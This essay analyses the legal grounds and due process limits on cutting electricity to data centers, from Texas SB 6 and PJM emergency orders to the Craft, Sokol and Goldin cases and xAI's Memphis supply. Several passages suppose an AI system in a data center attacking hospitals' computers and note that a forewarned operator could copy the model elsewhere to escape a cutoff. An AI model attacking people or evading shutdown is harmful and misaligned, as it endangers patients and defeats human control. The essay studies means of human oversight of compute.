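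Souder (2026), in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality*, wrote on October 15 that PJM had not used the authority, although the department had granted it nine times that year. PJM did not need it even when demand reached a preliminary record of about 168,000 MW on July 2. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* reports that data centers had already been curtailed under an order in May, but Souder is the better source because he runs PJM's system operations. No utility or data center has therefore yet had to meet the 15-minute target in a real emergency.

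PJM also wanted a standing arrangement that did not depend on repeated federal orders. It proposed letting new loads of 50 MW or more connect without bringing their own supply if they agreed to be curtailed as an emergency approached. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, rejected the plan on October 9. According to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*, FERC found that the plan would intrude on states' authority over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large loads.

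FERC approved a registry of large customers, which will record details such as each site's location, supply and schedule for adding load. PJM told Reuters that it lacks the authority to curtail individual sites and would have to rely on utilities and state governments, Tom's Hardware reported. The registry would help a state find a particular data center and decide where it belongs in the order of cuts, but would not give PJM the right to disconnect it.

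### Using the switch for another danger

Suppose the Texas grid has plenty of spare power when officials learn that an AI system in a new data center is attacking hospitals' computers. The utility may be physically able to cut off the site within minutes, but Senate Bill 6 gives it no ground for doing so, because there is no firm load shed and ERCOT has not run out of market services. Even if ERCOT had run out of them, an order to use backup power would leave the AI system running.

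The law ties compulsory curtailment to firm load shed, and the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) explains that the state must manage growth in demand "to prevent reliability risks". A court would therefore have little reason to read this rule about power shortages as a general power over dangerous computing, even if a lawyer for the state argued that the legislature wanted large loads to be controllable in any serious emergency.

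Officials could not easily get around this by asking ERCOT to declare a shortage, because ERCOT's records would show that it had power to spare, which the data center could use as evidence in court. If the AI system attacked the grid and caused a real shortage, the utility could curtail the site, but only while the load shed lasted. Chris Crosby, who runs the data center company Compass, told Inside Climate News that such critical events might last a few hours a year.

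The curtailment provision does not prevent a utility from using curtailment equipment on a different legal ground. If a fire made the site's wiring a known danger, the utility could rely on the ordinary hazard rule and open the breakers through the procedure it had prepared for a shortage. It could do the same under a valid court order. Senate Bill 6 could save time in these cases because the utility would already know which breakers to open and whom to call.

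The law is also more flexible for data centers that take power directly from an existing power plant. When the commission approves such an arrangement, it can require the customer to reduce its load "during certain events". The phrase is broad, but the commission may impose conditions only as necessary to maintain the reliability of the system, so a dangerous AI system would probably qualify as such an event only if it threatened the grid.

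Florida's clause is the most likely to cover a danger unrelated to the grid. It lists public safety separately from grid stability and wider outages, and it includes the broad phrase "other exceptional circumstance." The test also depends on the purpose of the interruption, so a utility might not have to prove the danger was real. If an AI system in a Florida data center were attacking hospitals, the utility could plausibly say it cut the power to protect the public.

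The data center would have good arguments against the broad reading. The clause is part of a law about tariffs, whose opening findings concern safe and reliable electricity and the costs that large customers can impose on others. A court might decide that "public safety" means keeping power available to people who need it, such as by cutting off a data center so that a hospital can stay on. Even under the broad reading, the clause would only prevent a contract from blocking the disconnection, and the utility would still need a ground in its tariff. The words "curtailment or interruption" also fit a temporary cut better than one that lasts until investigators have finished with the servers.

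Another part of the Florida law, subsection (7), applies even when there is no power shortage or emergency. Under it, a utility "may not knowingly provide electric service" to a large customer that is a foreign entity. That includes companies controlled by the government of a "foreign country of concern", companies based in such a country, and their subsidiaries. If one of these companies bought a running data center and the utility found out, the utility would apparently have to stop serving it. The ban depends on who the customer is, so it would not apply to an American company running the same AI system.

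In PJM's territory, the emergency orders apply only during a severe power shortage, when PJM has declared the highest level of grid emergency or is close to doing so. The 15-minute procedure is also meant to keep data centers running on their own generators. An official who wanted to stop a computation would need separate grounds for cutting the grid supply and a way to deal with the generators.

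Texas cities and cooperatives have more freedom to create a new ground for disconnection. Under Senate Bill 6, the commission may not limit their authority to impose further "electric service requirements" on large customers. A city utility could try to require a data center, as a condition of service, to accept disconnection if a named official finds that its computers pose an immediate danger to the public. This would be easiest before the data center signs its service agreement, since a customer already connected could object that the city had changed the terms.

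## Due process limits on cutting off a customer

A city that gives its utility a new ground for disconnecting data centers must still follow a fair procedure when using it. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars states and their cities from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means telling people what the government plans to do and letting them object first. The rule binds only state actors, the bodies whose acts count as the government's, so a data center's constitutional rights depend largely on who owns the local wires.

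### Two sets of meters in Memphis

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978). In October 1972, Willie and Mary Craft moved into a former duplex in Memphis, Tennessee, that still had two sets of gas and electric meters. In 1973 the city-owned utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), began sending them two bills a month. The Crafts hired a contractor to combine the meters, who did the job badly, and the second bill kept coming until January 1974. During this period MLGW cut off their service five times for nonpayment.

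Mary Craft missed work several times to go to MLGW's offices, where nobody gave her a satisfactory explanation or told her whom else to ask. The utility's final notices warned her to pay by a certain date or lose service, but did not mention any way to dispute the bill.

The Court first had to decide whether the Crafts had a property interest in continued service. Such an interest requires a "legitimate claim of entitlement", which must come from state law or some other source outside the Constitution. Tennessee law allowed a utility to stop serving a customer only for good cause, such as failure to pay a bill properly due, and a customer could sue to stop a wrongful cutoff. The Court compared the Crafts to public employees who have a property interest in their jobs because the government can fire them only for cause. If MLGW had been free to drop customers at will, the Crafts would probably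 have had no such interest.

Six justices then held that MLGW had not given the Crafts due process. The utility should have told them in its notice how to challenge the cutoff, and should have let them take their complaint to an employee with the power to correct the bill. The meeting could be informal, and the utility could still cut them off if it concluded that they owed the money. MLGW already waited at least 30 days between mailing a bill and ending service, so the Court doubted that a meeting would delay payment much. It did not decide whether some customers should also get a written decision or a chance to rebut the utility's records.

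Justice Stevens, joined by two colleagues, dissented. He agreed that the Crafts had a property interest but thought MLGW's existing arrangements were adequate. The notices carried a telephone number, and any of the 30 or 40 employees who answered it could delay a cutoff for three days. A customer could also pay the disputed bill and claim a refund, or sue for damages, and Stevens expected the threat of lawsuits to keep the utility careful. He did not think a city had to explain to adults how to complain about a bill.

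His argument is more convincing for a data center than for Mary Craft, because a large company has lawyers who know how to complain. Even the majority in *Craft* wrote that such a bare notice might have been adequate in other circumstances, and it stressed that MLGW's notices went to thousands of people with varying education and resources. A company could still insist on a meeting with someone with the authority to call off the disconnection.

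MLGW changed its notices. Graves, the lawyer who had argued the case for MLGW and lost, set out the revised notices in *Termination Procedures and the Due Process Clause as Applied to Municipal Utilities* (1980) as guidance for other city utilities.

### Customers of private utilities

Four years before the Crafts won, Catherine Jackson of York, Pennsylvania, lost a similar claim against a private company in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974). The company had closed her account in 1970 over alleged arrears, then supplied the house under another occupant's name until he left in August 1971. On October 7, an employee told Jackson that the meter had been tampered with. She asked the company to move the account to Robert Jackson, later identified as her 12-year-old son. Four days later, the company cut off the power without further notice.

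Jackson argued that the company was in effect part of the state because it had a monopoly, provided an essential service and was heavily regulated. The state's utility commission had also allowed the company's tariff, including the disconnection clause, to take effect. The Court held that none of this was enough, because there had to be a "sufficiently close nexus" between the state and the cutoff itself. The commission had never held a hearing on the clause, and its approval would not have turned the company's practice into state action unless the commission had ordered the practice. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a lone Philadelphia cab driver would presumably be a state actor too, since the same system of regulation covered taxis.

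Justice Douglas argued in his dissent that the majority should have considered the state's connections to the company together instead of dismissing them one at a time. He also noted that the tariff required reasonable notice before a cutoff for nonpayment, although it allowed the company to act without notice in cases of tampering.

MLGW had tried to rely on *Jackson* by claiming that it operated just like a private utility. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, rejected the comparison in *Craft v. Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division* (1976) because the city owned and controlled MLGW. MLGW raised the state action issue again when it asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but later abandoned the argument.

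A data center that gets its power from an investor-owned utility such as Dominion or AEP Ohio therefore usually cannot challenge a disconnection on due process grounds. It has to rely on the tariff, its service agreement, state law and the utility commission. The same is probably true of a cooperative's customers, because a cooperative is also privately owned, by its members. State rules or a contract can require more notice than the Constitution does, so these customers are not necessarily worse off. But where the rules allow a cutoff without notice, a private utility's customer generally has no constitutional right to notice.

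### Official pressure on a private utility

In *Jackson*, no official had asked for the cutoff. The result may be different if the government suggests it. *Silencing the Administrative State* (Delfino, 2024) describes two versions of the nexus test that courts use. One asks whether public institutions and officials are deeply involved in the private company's structure and operations. The other, more relevant to a cutoff, asks whether officials pushed the company into the decision. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Blum v. Yaretsky*, the state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it used "coercive power" or gave such significant encouragement that the law must treat the choice as the state's. Approving what the company wanted to do is not enough.

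In 1985, for example, the telephone company Mountain Bell cut off a business called Carlin Communications, which later sued. Carlin had run recorded sexual messages on numbers it got from Mountain Bell. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Firm May Bar Sex Messages, U.S. Court Rules*, schools and newspapers had criticized the phone company, and a deputy county attorney in Arizona had threatened to prosecute it if it kept providing the lines.

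In *Carlin Communications, Inc. v. Mountain States Telephone & Telegraph Co*, the federal appeals court treated the first suspension as state action because the state's threat had caused it. About ten days after the threat, Mountain Bell adopted its own policy against such messages, and the majority held that this policy was private. Judge Canby dissented on that point, as he saw no evidence that the state had ever withdrawn its threats.

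If a governor's aide asks an investor-owned utility whether a data center's wiring is safe, and the utility inspects the site and disconnects it for a hazard, that is probably still a private decision. If the state attorney general threatens to prosecute the utility's managers unless they cut the power, the cutoff is probably state action and the data center can claim due process. A strongly worded request without a threat would be harder to classify. The utility might say that it would have disconnected the data center anyway, and its emails from the time would be important evidence of whether that was true.

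Mountain Bell's solution would also be less useful to an electric utility, whose duty to serve would prevent it from simply adopting a policy against dangerous computing.

### How courts decide what process is due

Once a court finds state action and a property interest, it has to decide how much process the customer should get. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case about ending disability benefits, set out three factors that courts weigh:

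- how important the private interest is,
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much a better procedure would help,
- what the government needs, including the cost and trouble of the extra procedure.

In *Craft*, the Court found that all three factors favored a meeting before the cutoff. Losing heat or water even briefly can endanger health. Billing mistakes were also a real risk. In one set of complaints that New York's utility commission investigated, 16% led to adjustments in the customer's favor. A meeting with an employee would cost little.

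The Sixth Circuit's *Myers v. City of Alcoa* (1985) applied the same test to an alleged theft. On April 20, 1983, a worker for the city electric system in Alcoa, Tennessee, found that someone had replaced the meter at Elizabeth Myers's home with one stolen from another utility. Myers denied knowing about the swap. The city disconnected her that day without notice or a hearing. It restored service four months later, on August 19, the day after her criminal trial ended in acquittal.

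The trial judge in Myers's civil suit had ruled that she had no property interest, because theft at her home was undisputed and gave the city cause to disconnect her. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that a customer does not lose her right to a fair procedure simply because the utility has decided on its own that it has good cause. The procedure is how the city finds out whether it is right. The city should have told Myers it planned to disconnect her and let her discuss the theft first. It could also have protected itself by suing for triple damages over stolen electricity, as Tennessee law allowed.

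In a later concurrence, one judge agreed that Myers had a property interest but would have let the trial court decide how much process these unusual facts required and whether the city had provided it. Courts might therefore accept a quicker procedure for tampering than for a disputed bill.

*Myers* also matters in Ohio because the same appeals court covers that state. Ohio's rules for regulated utilities allow AEP Ohio to disconnect a business for tampering without notice, and *Jackson* protects the company from a due process claim. A city-owned utility in Ohio that did the same would be taking a legal risk.

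### Acting first in an emergency

The Constitution does not require officials to wait for a hearing while people are in danger. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city health officials demanded that a warehouse company hand over 47 barrels of poultry to be destroyed as unfit to eat. The company refused, arguing that it should get a hearing first. The Supreme Court held that the city could destroy dangerous food without a prior hearing. The company could sue afterward, and the officials would then have to prove that the poultry had been unfit to eat.

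*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) is a closer match for a data center because it involved stopping active businesses. A federal law required officials to halt mining at once if an inspection showed an immediate danger to the public or an imminent risk of significant environmental harm. The Supreme Court upheld this power. The law set standards for inspectors and gave mine operators a quick review. An operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and an order to halt mining expired after 30 days unless the government held an informal hearing.

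If a data center's switchgear were on fire, a city utility could rely on these cases to disconnect the power first and explain afterward. The city would then have to offer a prompt hearing, where the company could argue that there had been no danger or that it had fixed the problem. Neither case sets a single deadline for all emergencies, but a city that kept a site disconnected for months without hearing from its owner would probably violate due process.

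The exception affects only the timing of the hearing and does not give the utility a ground for disconnection. In *Hodel*, Congress had already told inspectors when to stop a mine, whereas few utility rules cover what a customer's computers do. The risk of error would also be much greater with a dangerous AI system than with a fire, because a utility's engineers can recognize a burning transformer but have no particular expertise in judging whether a model is attacking a hospital. A city would have a better defense if it acted on evidence from investigators or the hospital.

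### The utility in *Craft* and xAI

MLGW still supplies Memphis, and its customers now include xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Louisville Public Media's *TVA approves power agreement for Elon Musk's supercomputer* (2024) reported that xAI's power contract is with MLGW. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power producer, sells MLGW its electricity and had to approve the request to serve xAI. Opponents warned in *Memphis Coalition Comments to TVA re Request to Serve xAI* (2024) that xAI's site would become MLGW's largest electricity customer.

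According to MLGW's *xAI Update* (2025), the site was receiving 142 megawatts through a new substation and another 8 megawatts through an older one. A second request for 150 megawatts was awaiting TVA's decision. To cut off the site, MLGW would have to disconnect it from both substations. It would also have to provide due process because it is part of the city government.

xAI would have a good argument that its service is property. Sink (2024), MLGW's general counsel, wrote to TVA's board that her utility is the city's sole provider and by law cannot refuse service that a customer can reasonably demand and it can reasonably furnish. She added that MLGW had treated xAI like similar customers. The company signed four standard electric service agreements, MLGW (2024) reported. If those agreements had allowed MLGW to end service whenever it liked, the property argument would be weaker, but standard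 terms and a duty to serve point the other way.

xAI's status as a company makes little difference. Corporations have counted as "persons" under the Fourteenth Amendment since the 1880s, and the Chicago warehouse was also a company. If MLGW wanted to disconnect xAI over a disputed bill, it would have to explain how to challenge the decision and offer a meeting with somebody who could change it. xAI has less protection against curtailment because it signed an agreement with MLGW and TVA to cut its use of grid power when demand is high. It could hardly claim a right to uninterrupted service at those times.

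The size of xAI's losses could help or hurt its case. Suppose MLGW claims xAI owes $5 million, xAI disputes the bill, and each day offline would cost xAI $3 million. Waiting two days for a meeting would cost the utility very little, while a mistaken two-day cutoff would cost xAI $6 million, more than the whole bill. A court would probably require the meeting before any cutoff.

But the Court in *Craft* was mainly worried about people's health, and it doubted that lawsuits would protect families whose disputes were too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A data center's losses are mostly money, and its owner can afford to sue, so a hearing before the cutoff is less necessary, at least if damages would cover the loss. Damages might not cover it, because tariffs often limit a utility's liability for lost profits, as AEP Ohio's does. The customer could cite such a limit to argue for a hearing before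 the cutoff.

The customer may also be entitled to time for an orderly shutdown. The Sixth Circuit noted in *Myers* that Tennessee law requires a utility to act reasonably when a cutoff would obviously endanger the customer's property. An MLGW manager who knew that a sudden loss of power would ruin equipment would be wise to warn the site's staff first, unless the danger was too urgent to wait.

If xAI's building were in Dominion's territory, its lawyers would start with Dominion's tariff and the service agreement, then go to Virginia's utility commission or a court. They would need evidence of official pressure on Dominion to make a constitutional claim. Data centers served by a city utility therefore have a constitutional protection that they would lack as customers of a private utility, even if both utilities used the same equipment and gave the same notice.

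This protection covers only the power that the city supplies. MLGW (2025) said in July that it was not powering Colossus 2, xAI's second supercomputer in the area, and that the ordinary account at that address used about half a megawatt. Disconnecting that account at the time would not have cut the supercomputer's main supply.

### Complaints and lawsuits

A data center that receives a disconnection notice from an investor-owned utility can complain to the utility and then to the state's utility commission. In Ohio, however, a complaint automatically delays a disconnection only if it is for nonpayment. The Tennessee commission did not regulate MLGW at the time of *Craft*, so a dissatisfied customer could appeal to MLGW's own board instead. That board might be unsympathetic to a company challenging a policy the board had approved.

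A customer can also go to court. Under the Tennessee law that the Court described, a customer may be able to get an order against a threatened wrongful cutoff, or sue afterward for damages or a refund. That law also applies to private utilities because it does not depend on state action. The case that established the rule on disputed bills involved an electric cooperative.

A customer with a due process claim can sue in federal court under Section 1983, the civil rights statute that the Crafts and Myers used. The customer does not have to exhaust state remedies first, as Justice Douglas pointed out in *Jackson*. The Crafts could sue only MLGW's officials, because courts did not then treat a city as a "person" under that law. The Supreme Court changed this in *Monell v. Department of Social Services*, five weeks after the Crafts won, so a data center today could sue the city.

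The company would ask for an order to keep the power on, or to close the breakers again if the utility has already opened them, and the judge would apply the usual test for an injunction. Speed matters more to the company than a final ruling. The Crafts sued in February 1974 and did not win in the Supreme Court until May 1978. Myers sued nearly three months after her cutoff, and her acquittal, rather than the suit, got the power back on.

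Businesses can also wait a long time for an answer. Carlin, the telephone message company, won an injunction from the trial court after it lost its service in 1985. Mountain Bell appealed, and the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction in *Carlin Communications, Inc. v. Mountain States Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1987), decided on September 14, four months after the argument. The court held that Mountain Bell was free to apply its own policy. Carlin had waited roughly two years to learn that it had no right to the service, even though the first suspension had been state action.

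## Disconnection at the request of police, fire and building officials

In the Carlin case, a prosecutor got telephone lines cut off by threatening the phone company. Officials usually have less drastic options. A police chief can ask the utility to disconnect a customer, and a building official can order the disconnection under a code that grants that power. The utility's rules may let it stop supplying a customer who uses electricity illegally, in which case the police only have to provide the evidence. A data center's lawyers would want to know whether the utility was relying on a request, an order or its own rules, because a request alone may not give the utility a legal ground for the cutoff.

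Under the version of New Hampshire's disconnection rule, Puc 1203.11, that Justia publishes, a utility must normally send a business customer written notice postmarked 14 days before the cutoff. It can skip the notice if there is a "clear and present danger to life, health or physical property", among other reasons, but must then tell the state's utility commission within 48 hours unless police, fire or other emergency officials asked for the cutoff.

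When officials request a disconnection, the utility therefore does not have to make a report. The request does not oblige it to disconnect the customer, and one of the listed reasons apparently still has to exist. If the police called about an AI system that was attacking hospitals, the utility would have to decide whether that was a clear and present danger. The wording is broad enough to cover it, since the danger does not have to come from the customer's wiring. But a utility reluctant to disconnect could point out that the rule does not require it to know of dangers or to ensure against them.

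### Orders under a building or fire code

Building officials can often authorize a disconnection, not just request one. Most US states base their building codes on the International Building Code, a model text that they adopt with their own changes. The model allows a building official to authorize disconnection in an emergency when this is necessary to eliminate an immediate hazard to life or property. The official must notify the utility beforehand and, wherever possible, the building's owner and occupant. If there is no time to warn the owner and occupant, the official must notify them in writing as soon as practical afterward.

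This authority would work well if a data center's batteries caught fire, but badly against a dangerous AI system, even one that threatened lives. It covers buildings and the systems that building codes regulate, such as wiring, but not the software that a server runs.

Some codes allow officials to disconnect equipment without an emergency. The electrical by-law of Vancouver, Canada, prohibits connecting electrical equipment to a power source without the City Electrician's approval. If equipment does not comply with the by-law, the City Electrician may disconnect it or have someone else do so. A data center that connected a new transformer without approval could lose the use of it even if the transformer was safe.

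Firefighters also cut power at fires. The City of Vancouver's *Restoring utility services after an emergency* tells owners that crews may have shut off their utilities as a safety precaution or to prevent further damage. Cutting power to a house is fairly simple, but at a data center a sensible crew would leave it to the utility's dispatchers.

### Utah's rule on illegal use

The Utah Administrative Code's *Customer Relations* lets an electric utility stop supplying a customer if any of the customer's equipment is unsafe, or if a law, regulation or city ordinance forbids using electricity with that equipment, whether or not the equipment is dangerous. The utility does not need an official's request or a conviction, and it can rely on the law until a court declares that law invalid.

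Suppose a Utah city passed an ordinance against running AI models that had failed a safety test. The utility could disconnect a data center that ran one. If the data center's operator argued that the ordinance was unconstitutional, it would have to persuade a court before it could get its power back on that ground.

Without an ordinance like this, the rule is harder to use. Computer crime laws forbid breaking into a hospital's network but not supplying electricity to a server. The data center could argue that its equipment was legal and that somebody had misused it. The utility could reply that the law forbade this use of the equipment. Ohio's ground for disconnecting service that violates the law leaves room for a similar argument. Utah's rule also permits the utility to stop service but does not require it to, and a utility that valued the customer's business might wait until somebody forced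 it to act.

### Sokol's telephones

Utility rules give little detail on how much evidence the police need, but two California cases about telephones provide more. In 1948 the state's utility commission told telephone and telegraph companies to disconnect any customer they had reasonable cause to believe was using the service to break the law. A written notice from any law enforcement official was enough to establish reasonable cause. The phone company in the first case had this order in its tariff, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (1965).

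*Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission*, a 1966 decision of the Supreme Court of California, describes how Edgar Sokol lost his phone service after a letter from the police. Sokol ran a club that telephoned horse-racing predictions to its members, which both sides agreed was legal. On October 11, 1961, San Francisco's police chief wrote to the phone company that he had reasonable cause to connect Sokol's phones with illegal bookmaking, and the company disconnected them two days later. Sokol complained to the commission on October 18 and got service back temporarily on October 27. In January 1962 the commission found too little evidence of illegal use and made the restoration permanent, but the cutoff had already ruined his business.

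The court struck down the commission's rule because nobody had to review the "bare allegations of the police" before the company acted. Under any new rule, the police would have to satisfy an impartial tribunal that they had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the customer was using the service illegally. The procedure would have to be comparable to asking a magistrate for a search warrant. After the cutoff, the customer would have to get a prompt chance to challenge the police and recover the service.

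California's attorney general argued that a warning would give bookmakers time to arrange new phone numbers. The court replied that police could get a tribunal's authorization without warning the customer. The company had taken two days to act on the chief's letter, and the court saw no great obstacle to getting authorization as quickly.

The court treated the cutoff as state action because the commission's rule compelled the company to obey the police. A Rhode Island court had reached the opposite result in a 1954 case in which a phone company had removed a customer's telephone at the express request of the police.

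### Goldin's answering services

The California commission's next rule, rule 31, required a magistrate's written finding of probable cause. Marvin Goldin, who ran telephone answering services in Los Angeles County, challenged it after police concluded that his lines were helping to arrange prostitution. According to the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Goldin v. Public Utilities Commission* (1979), a judge signed the finding on March 7, 1977, and the phone company cut off 39 lines on March 11 without warning Goldin. He complained on March 14, and a hearing began a week later. He got temporary service on April 5, after 25 days without service. On July 26 the commission ruled against him and ended the temporary service.

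The court accepted that the police could act without warning Goldin, who might have used the time to get new lines and tell his customers. But it found rule 31 too broad because it allowed an immediate cutoff over any illegal act. The court contrasted using a phone to plan a series of bombings with using one to plan a petty theft. For a cutoff before any hearing, the magistrate must also find probable cause to believe that the acts will create significant dangers to public health, safety or welfare unless officials act at once. The rule also had to guarantee an early hearing.

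Goldin lost anyway, because the evidence met this higher standard and he had received a hearing ten days after the cutoff. All seven justices agreed on that, but three objected to the commission's order barring him from getting new business lines anywhere in California without its permission, because he might want a phone for something lawful.

Rule 31 also required the police to prove the illegal use at the hearing. A customer could ask in writing for the service back, and the company had to restore it after 15 days unless the police objected in writing.

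California later used *Goldin* to support a narrower power. *CA Pub Util Code Section 5322* provides for disconnecting the telephones of household movers who advertise without a permit, and the legislature declared this consistent with the decision. In one case, the California Public Utilities Commission refused to restore an unlicensed mover's phone because he seemed likely to resume business. The commission did not have to decide whether this activity was dangerous enough to justify disconnection, because the legislature had already decided that it justified disconnection.

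Under an older federal rule on gambling, 18 U.S.C. 1084(d), law enforcement can notify a telephone company or other communications carrier in writing that a customer is using its facilities to transmit or receive illegal gambling information across state lines. The carrier must then end the service after reasonable notice to the customer. It is not liable for complying, and the customer can ask a court or agency to restore the service. The statute does not require a magistrate's finding. In *Sokol*, the court cited the statute's notice requirement as a sign that some delay would not prevent the police from enforcing gambling laws.

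### What carries over to electricity

Rule 31 covered only telephone and telegraph companies, and section 1084(d) covers only communications carriers, so neither would let the police compel an electric utility to disconnect a data center. The courts' reasoning about due process could still apply to electricity, because the court in *Goldin* relied on *Craft*, a case about gas and electricity, to hold that telephone service was property. If California required electric utilities to disconnect anyone the police named, its courts would probably demand a magistrate's finding there too. Courts in other states could disagree.

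The reason given in *Goldin* for not warning the customer also applies to an AI system. A data center company that knew a cutoff was coming could copy a model to another site, much as Goldin could have moved his customers to other numbers. An attack on hospitals would easily count as a significant danger to public safety if the police could show that it was happening.

But a large data center would have an argument that Goldin did not. The court upheld the cutoff because the commission had found that Goldin used the 39 lines "continually and systematically" for prostitution, and it warned that cutting off lines that also carried lawful business would be a different matter. If a data center rents servers to a thousand companies and one of them runs the dangerous system, disconnecting the site also stops the other 999. A judge might reasonably ask why the operator could not turn off only that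 customer's machines. The police would need a good answer, such as evidence that the operator had refused or that the system had spread through the building.

### Party houses in Los Angeles

In August 2020, Los Angeles cut off electricity because of large parties, not faulty wiring. The city owns its utility, the Department of Water and Power. On August 5, Mayor Eric Garcetti announced that he would authorize shutoffs at properties that kept hosting large parties in violation of COVID-19 health orders. Police would verify a gathering, give notice to repeat offenders and start the process of asking the utility to cut them off within 48 hours, according to WGCU News' *Los Angeles Mayor Says City May Shut Off Water, Power At Houses* (2020). Two days later, the City of Los Angeles (2020) banned most gatherings under the mayor's emergency powers.

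Police delivered an initial warning to a house on Appian Way, in the Hollywood Hills, on August 8 and a final notice on August 14. KSL NewsRadio's *Los Angeles mayor shuts off utilities at Hollywood Hills ‘party house’* (2020) reports that crews disconnected the house's utilities at 1 p.m. on August 19, when nobody was there.

The city moved a little faster against a house in the Cahuenga Pass area. According to TurnTo23's *LA mayor shuts off utilities to homes holding parties during pandemic*, police posted warnings there on August 24, and there was another party at the house the following Sunday. Garcetti authorized the shutoff on September 1, eight days after the warnings.

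Asked whether the plan was constitutional, Garcetti replied, "You're breaking the law", according to NBC Los Angeles' *DWP Authorized to Cut Utilities at Party Homes, Mayor Announces* (2020). That does not answer the due process objection, because *Craft* and *Myers* required city utilities to hear the customer's side before disconnecting service. Garcetti's procedure, as he announced it, included notice but no meeting with anyone who could call off the shutoff. The city could have relied on the emergency exception, but it would have had to explain why it could wait five days to cut the power but had no time for a meeting.

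Los Angeles is nevertheless a useful example for a city worried about a data center. The mayor had an order that made the activity illegal, the police confirmed it was happening, and the utility was part of the same government. The Department of Water and Power did not have to decide how dangerous a party was. That June, the smaller town of Oxford, Massachusetts, had similarly shut off a gym's water and electricity after the owner repeatedly defied the state's shutdown order, WGCU News reported.

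### Cannabis inspections in Surrey

Surrey, British Columbia, used electricity records to look for indoor cannabis growers, who used a lot of power and sometimes had dangerous wiring. A 2006 provincial law required electricity companies to give cities information about residents with certain patterns of consumption, according to *Arkinstall v. The City of Surrey*, a case summary by the B.C. Civil Liberties Association. Surrey told heavy users to expect an inspection. If an owner refused, or if the inspection team found a growing operation, the city had the power shut off, according to a news report reposted by Rave Radio.

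The teams consisted of a safety officer, a fire official and two police officers, according to CTV News' *Inspect suspect grow ops but cops stay outside*. Jason Arkinstall and Jennifer Green were willing to let the inspectors into their house, but not police without a warrant. They denied growing cannabis and attributed their high electricity consumption to a pool, steam room, hot tub, greenhouse and central air conditioning, according to CTV News' *Grow ops require warrants for search, court rules*.

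In his court filing, quoted in Media Awareness Project's *Judge Pulls Plug On Hydro Defence*, Arkinstall said that he refused to admit the police on May 28, 2007, and that the power went off after a visit on May 31. The couple and their young son moved to a hotel.

Media Awareness Project's *Judge Warns Cops To Get Warrants* reports that in October 2008 the trial judge upheld the provincial law but said Surrey had been wrong to disconnect the house. On May 20, 2010, nearly three years after the cutoff, the province's Court of Appeal ruled that the provisions letting inspectors enter homes without a warrant violated the right against unreasonable searches in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and struck them down (BCCLA 2010).

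After the ruling, Surrey's fire chief said that getting a warrant would add some time but that the inspection program would continue, according to the Surrey Leader's *Grow Op Program Will Continue, Fire Chief Says* (2010). Nearby Richmond suspended its own inspection bylaw, which had helped it shut down 91 growing operations, according to Media Awareness Project's *Electrical Safety Bylaw Ruled Unconstitutional* (2010).

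Electricity records would be even less helpful in finding a dangerous AI system, because a high bill is unusual for a house but normal for a large data center. Officials would probably need to examine the servers or their network traffic, and a company that refused to let them in could make the same argument as Arkinstall. The argument might be less successful, since the Canadian ruling was about homes, but a city that disconnected a data center simply because its owner had asked for a warrant would risk a similar lawsuit.

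### Why a utility would comply

A utility manager whom the police ask to disconnect a data center will want to know whether the police have the authority to order it, and who will pay if the police are wrong. An investor-owned electric utility has no general duty to disconnect a customer at a police chief's request. The Los Angeles utility had the mayor's authorization, and Sokol's phone company had an order from the commission that regulated it and could have faced penalties for refusing.

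An order also protects the utility from lawsuits. In *Sokol*, the court held that the phone company owed no damages for obeying the commission's rule, even though the rule was unconstitutional. It compared the company to a private citizen who helps a police officer make an arrest because refusing would be a crime. It would be unfair to make the citizen pay if the officer was wrong. A utility that merely agreed to a request could not argue that the law left it no choice. Rule 31 and section 1084(d) both dealt with this by protecting phone companies that complied.

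New Hampshire's rule on requests contains no such protection, so the utility's lawyers would probably ask the police for a written order. The order could help the data center bring a due process claim, but it would give the utility a much better defense against damages.

The manager can be less cautious about disconnecting a customer when the utility's own crew can see the hazard, such as smoke from a data center's switchgear. The crew could not check what the police said about an AI system. The Supreme Court of California rejected the idea that a phone company should investigate police claims itself, because that would give a private company the work of the police and the courts.

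Someone else therefore has to decide that the danger is real and put that in writing. In Goldin's case a judge did this, but the phone company still took four days to cut off the lines. An electric utility could open its breakers much sooner, especially if the judge's order set a deadline.

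## Court orders that cut or stop a site's power

In *Goldin*, the police needed a judge's written finding before the phone company had to act. Neighbors, advocacy groups and cities can also seek a judge's order by filing a lawsuit. A court can order a data center to stop operating even if its utility is willing to keep supplying it. But the plaintiff has to show that the operator is probably breaking a law or violating someone's rights, and then persuade the judge that the problem can't wait for a trial.

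### Who can sue

Neighbors can sue over a private nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with the use of their land. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* describes a proposed class action by residents of a Mississippi suburb, who say a noisy power plant has lowered their home values and quality of life. Neighbors who win such a case may get money or a limit on the noise rather than a shutdown.

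A city can sue over a breach of its zoning code, which controls what owners may do on each piece of land. Cities and state attorneys general can also sue over a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. Public nuisance is the most flexible claim, and courts disagree about how much it covers. Oklahoma's attorney general used it to win $465 million from Johnson & Johnson over the opioid crisis, but the state's supreme court threw out the judgment in 2021 because it would not extend nuisance law to the sale of a legal product. An attorney general who called an AI system a public nuisance could expect a similar objection.

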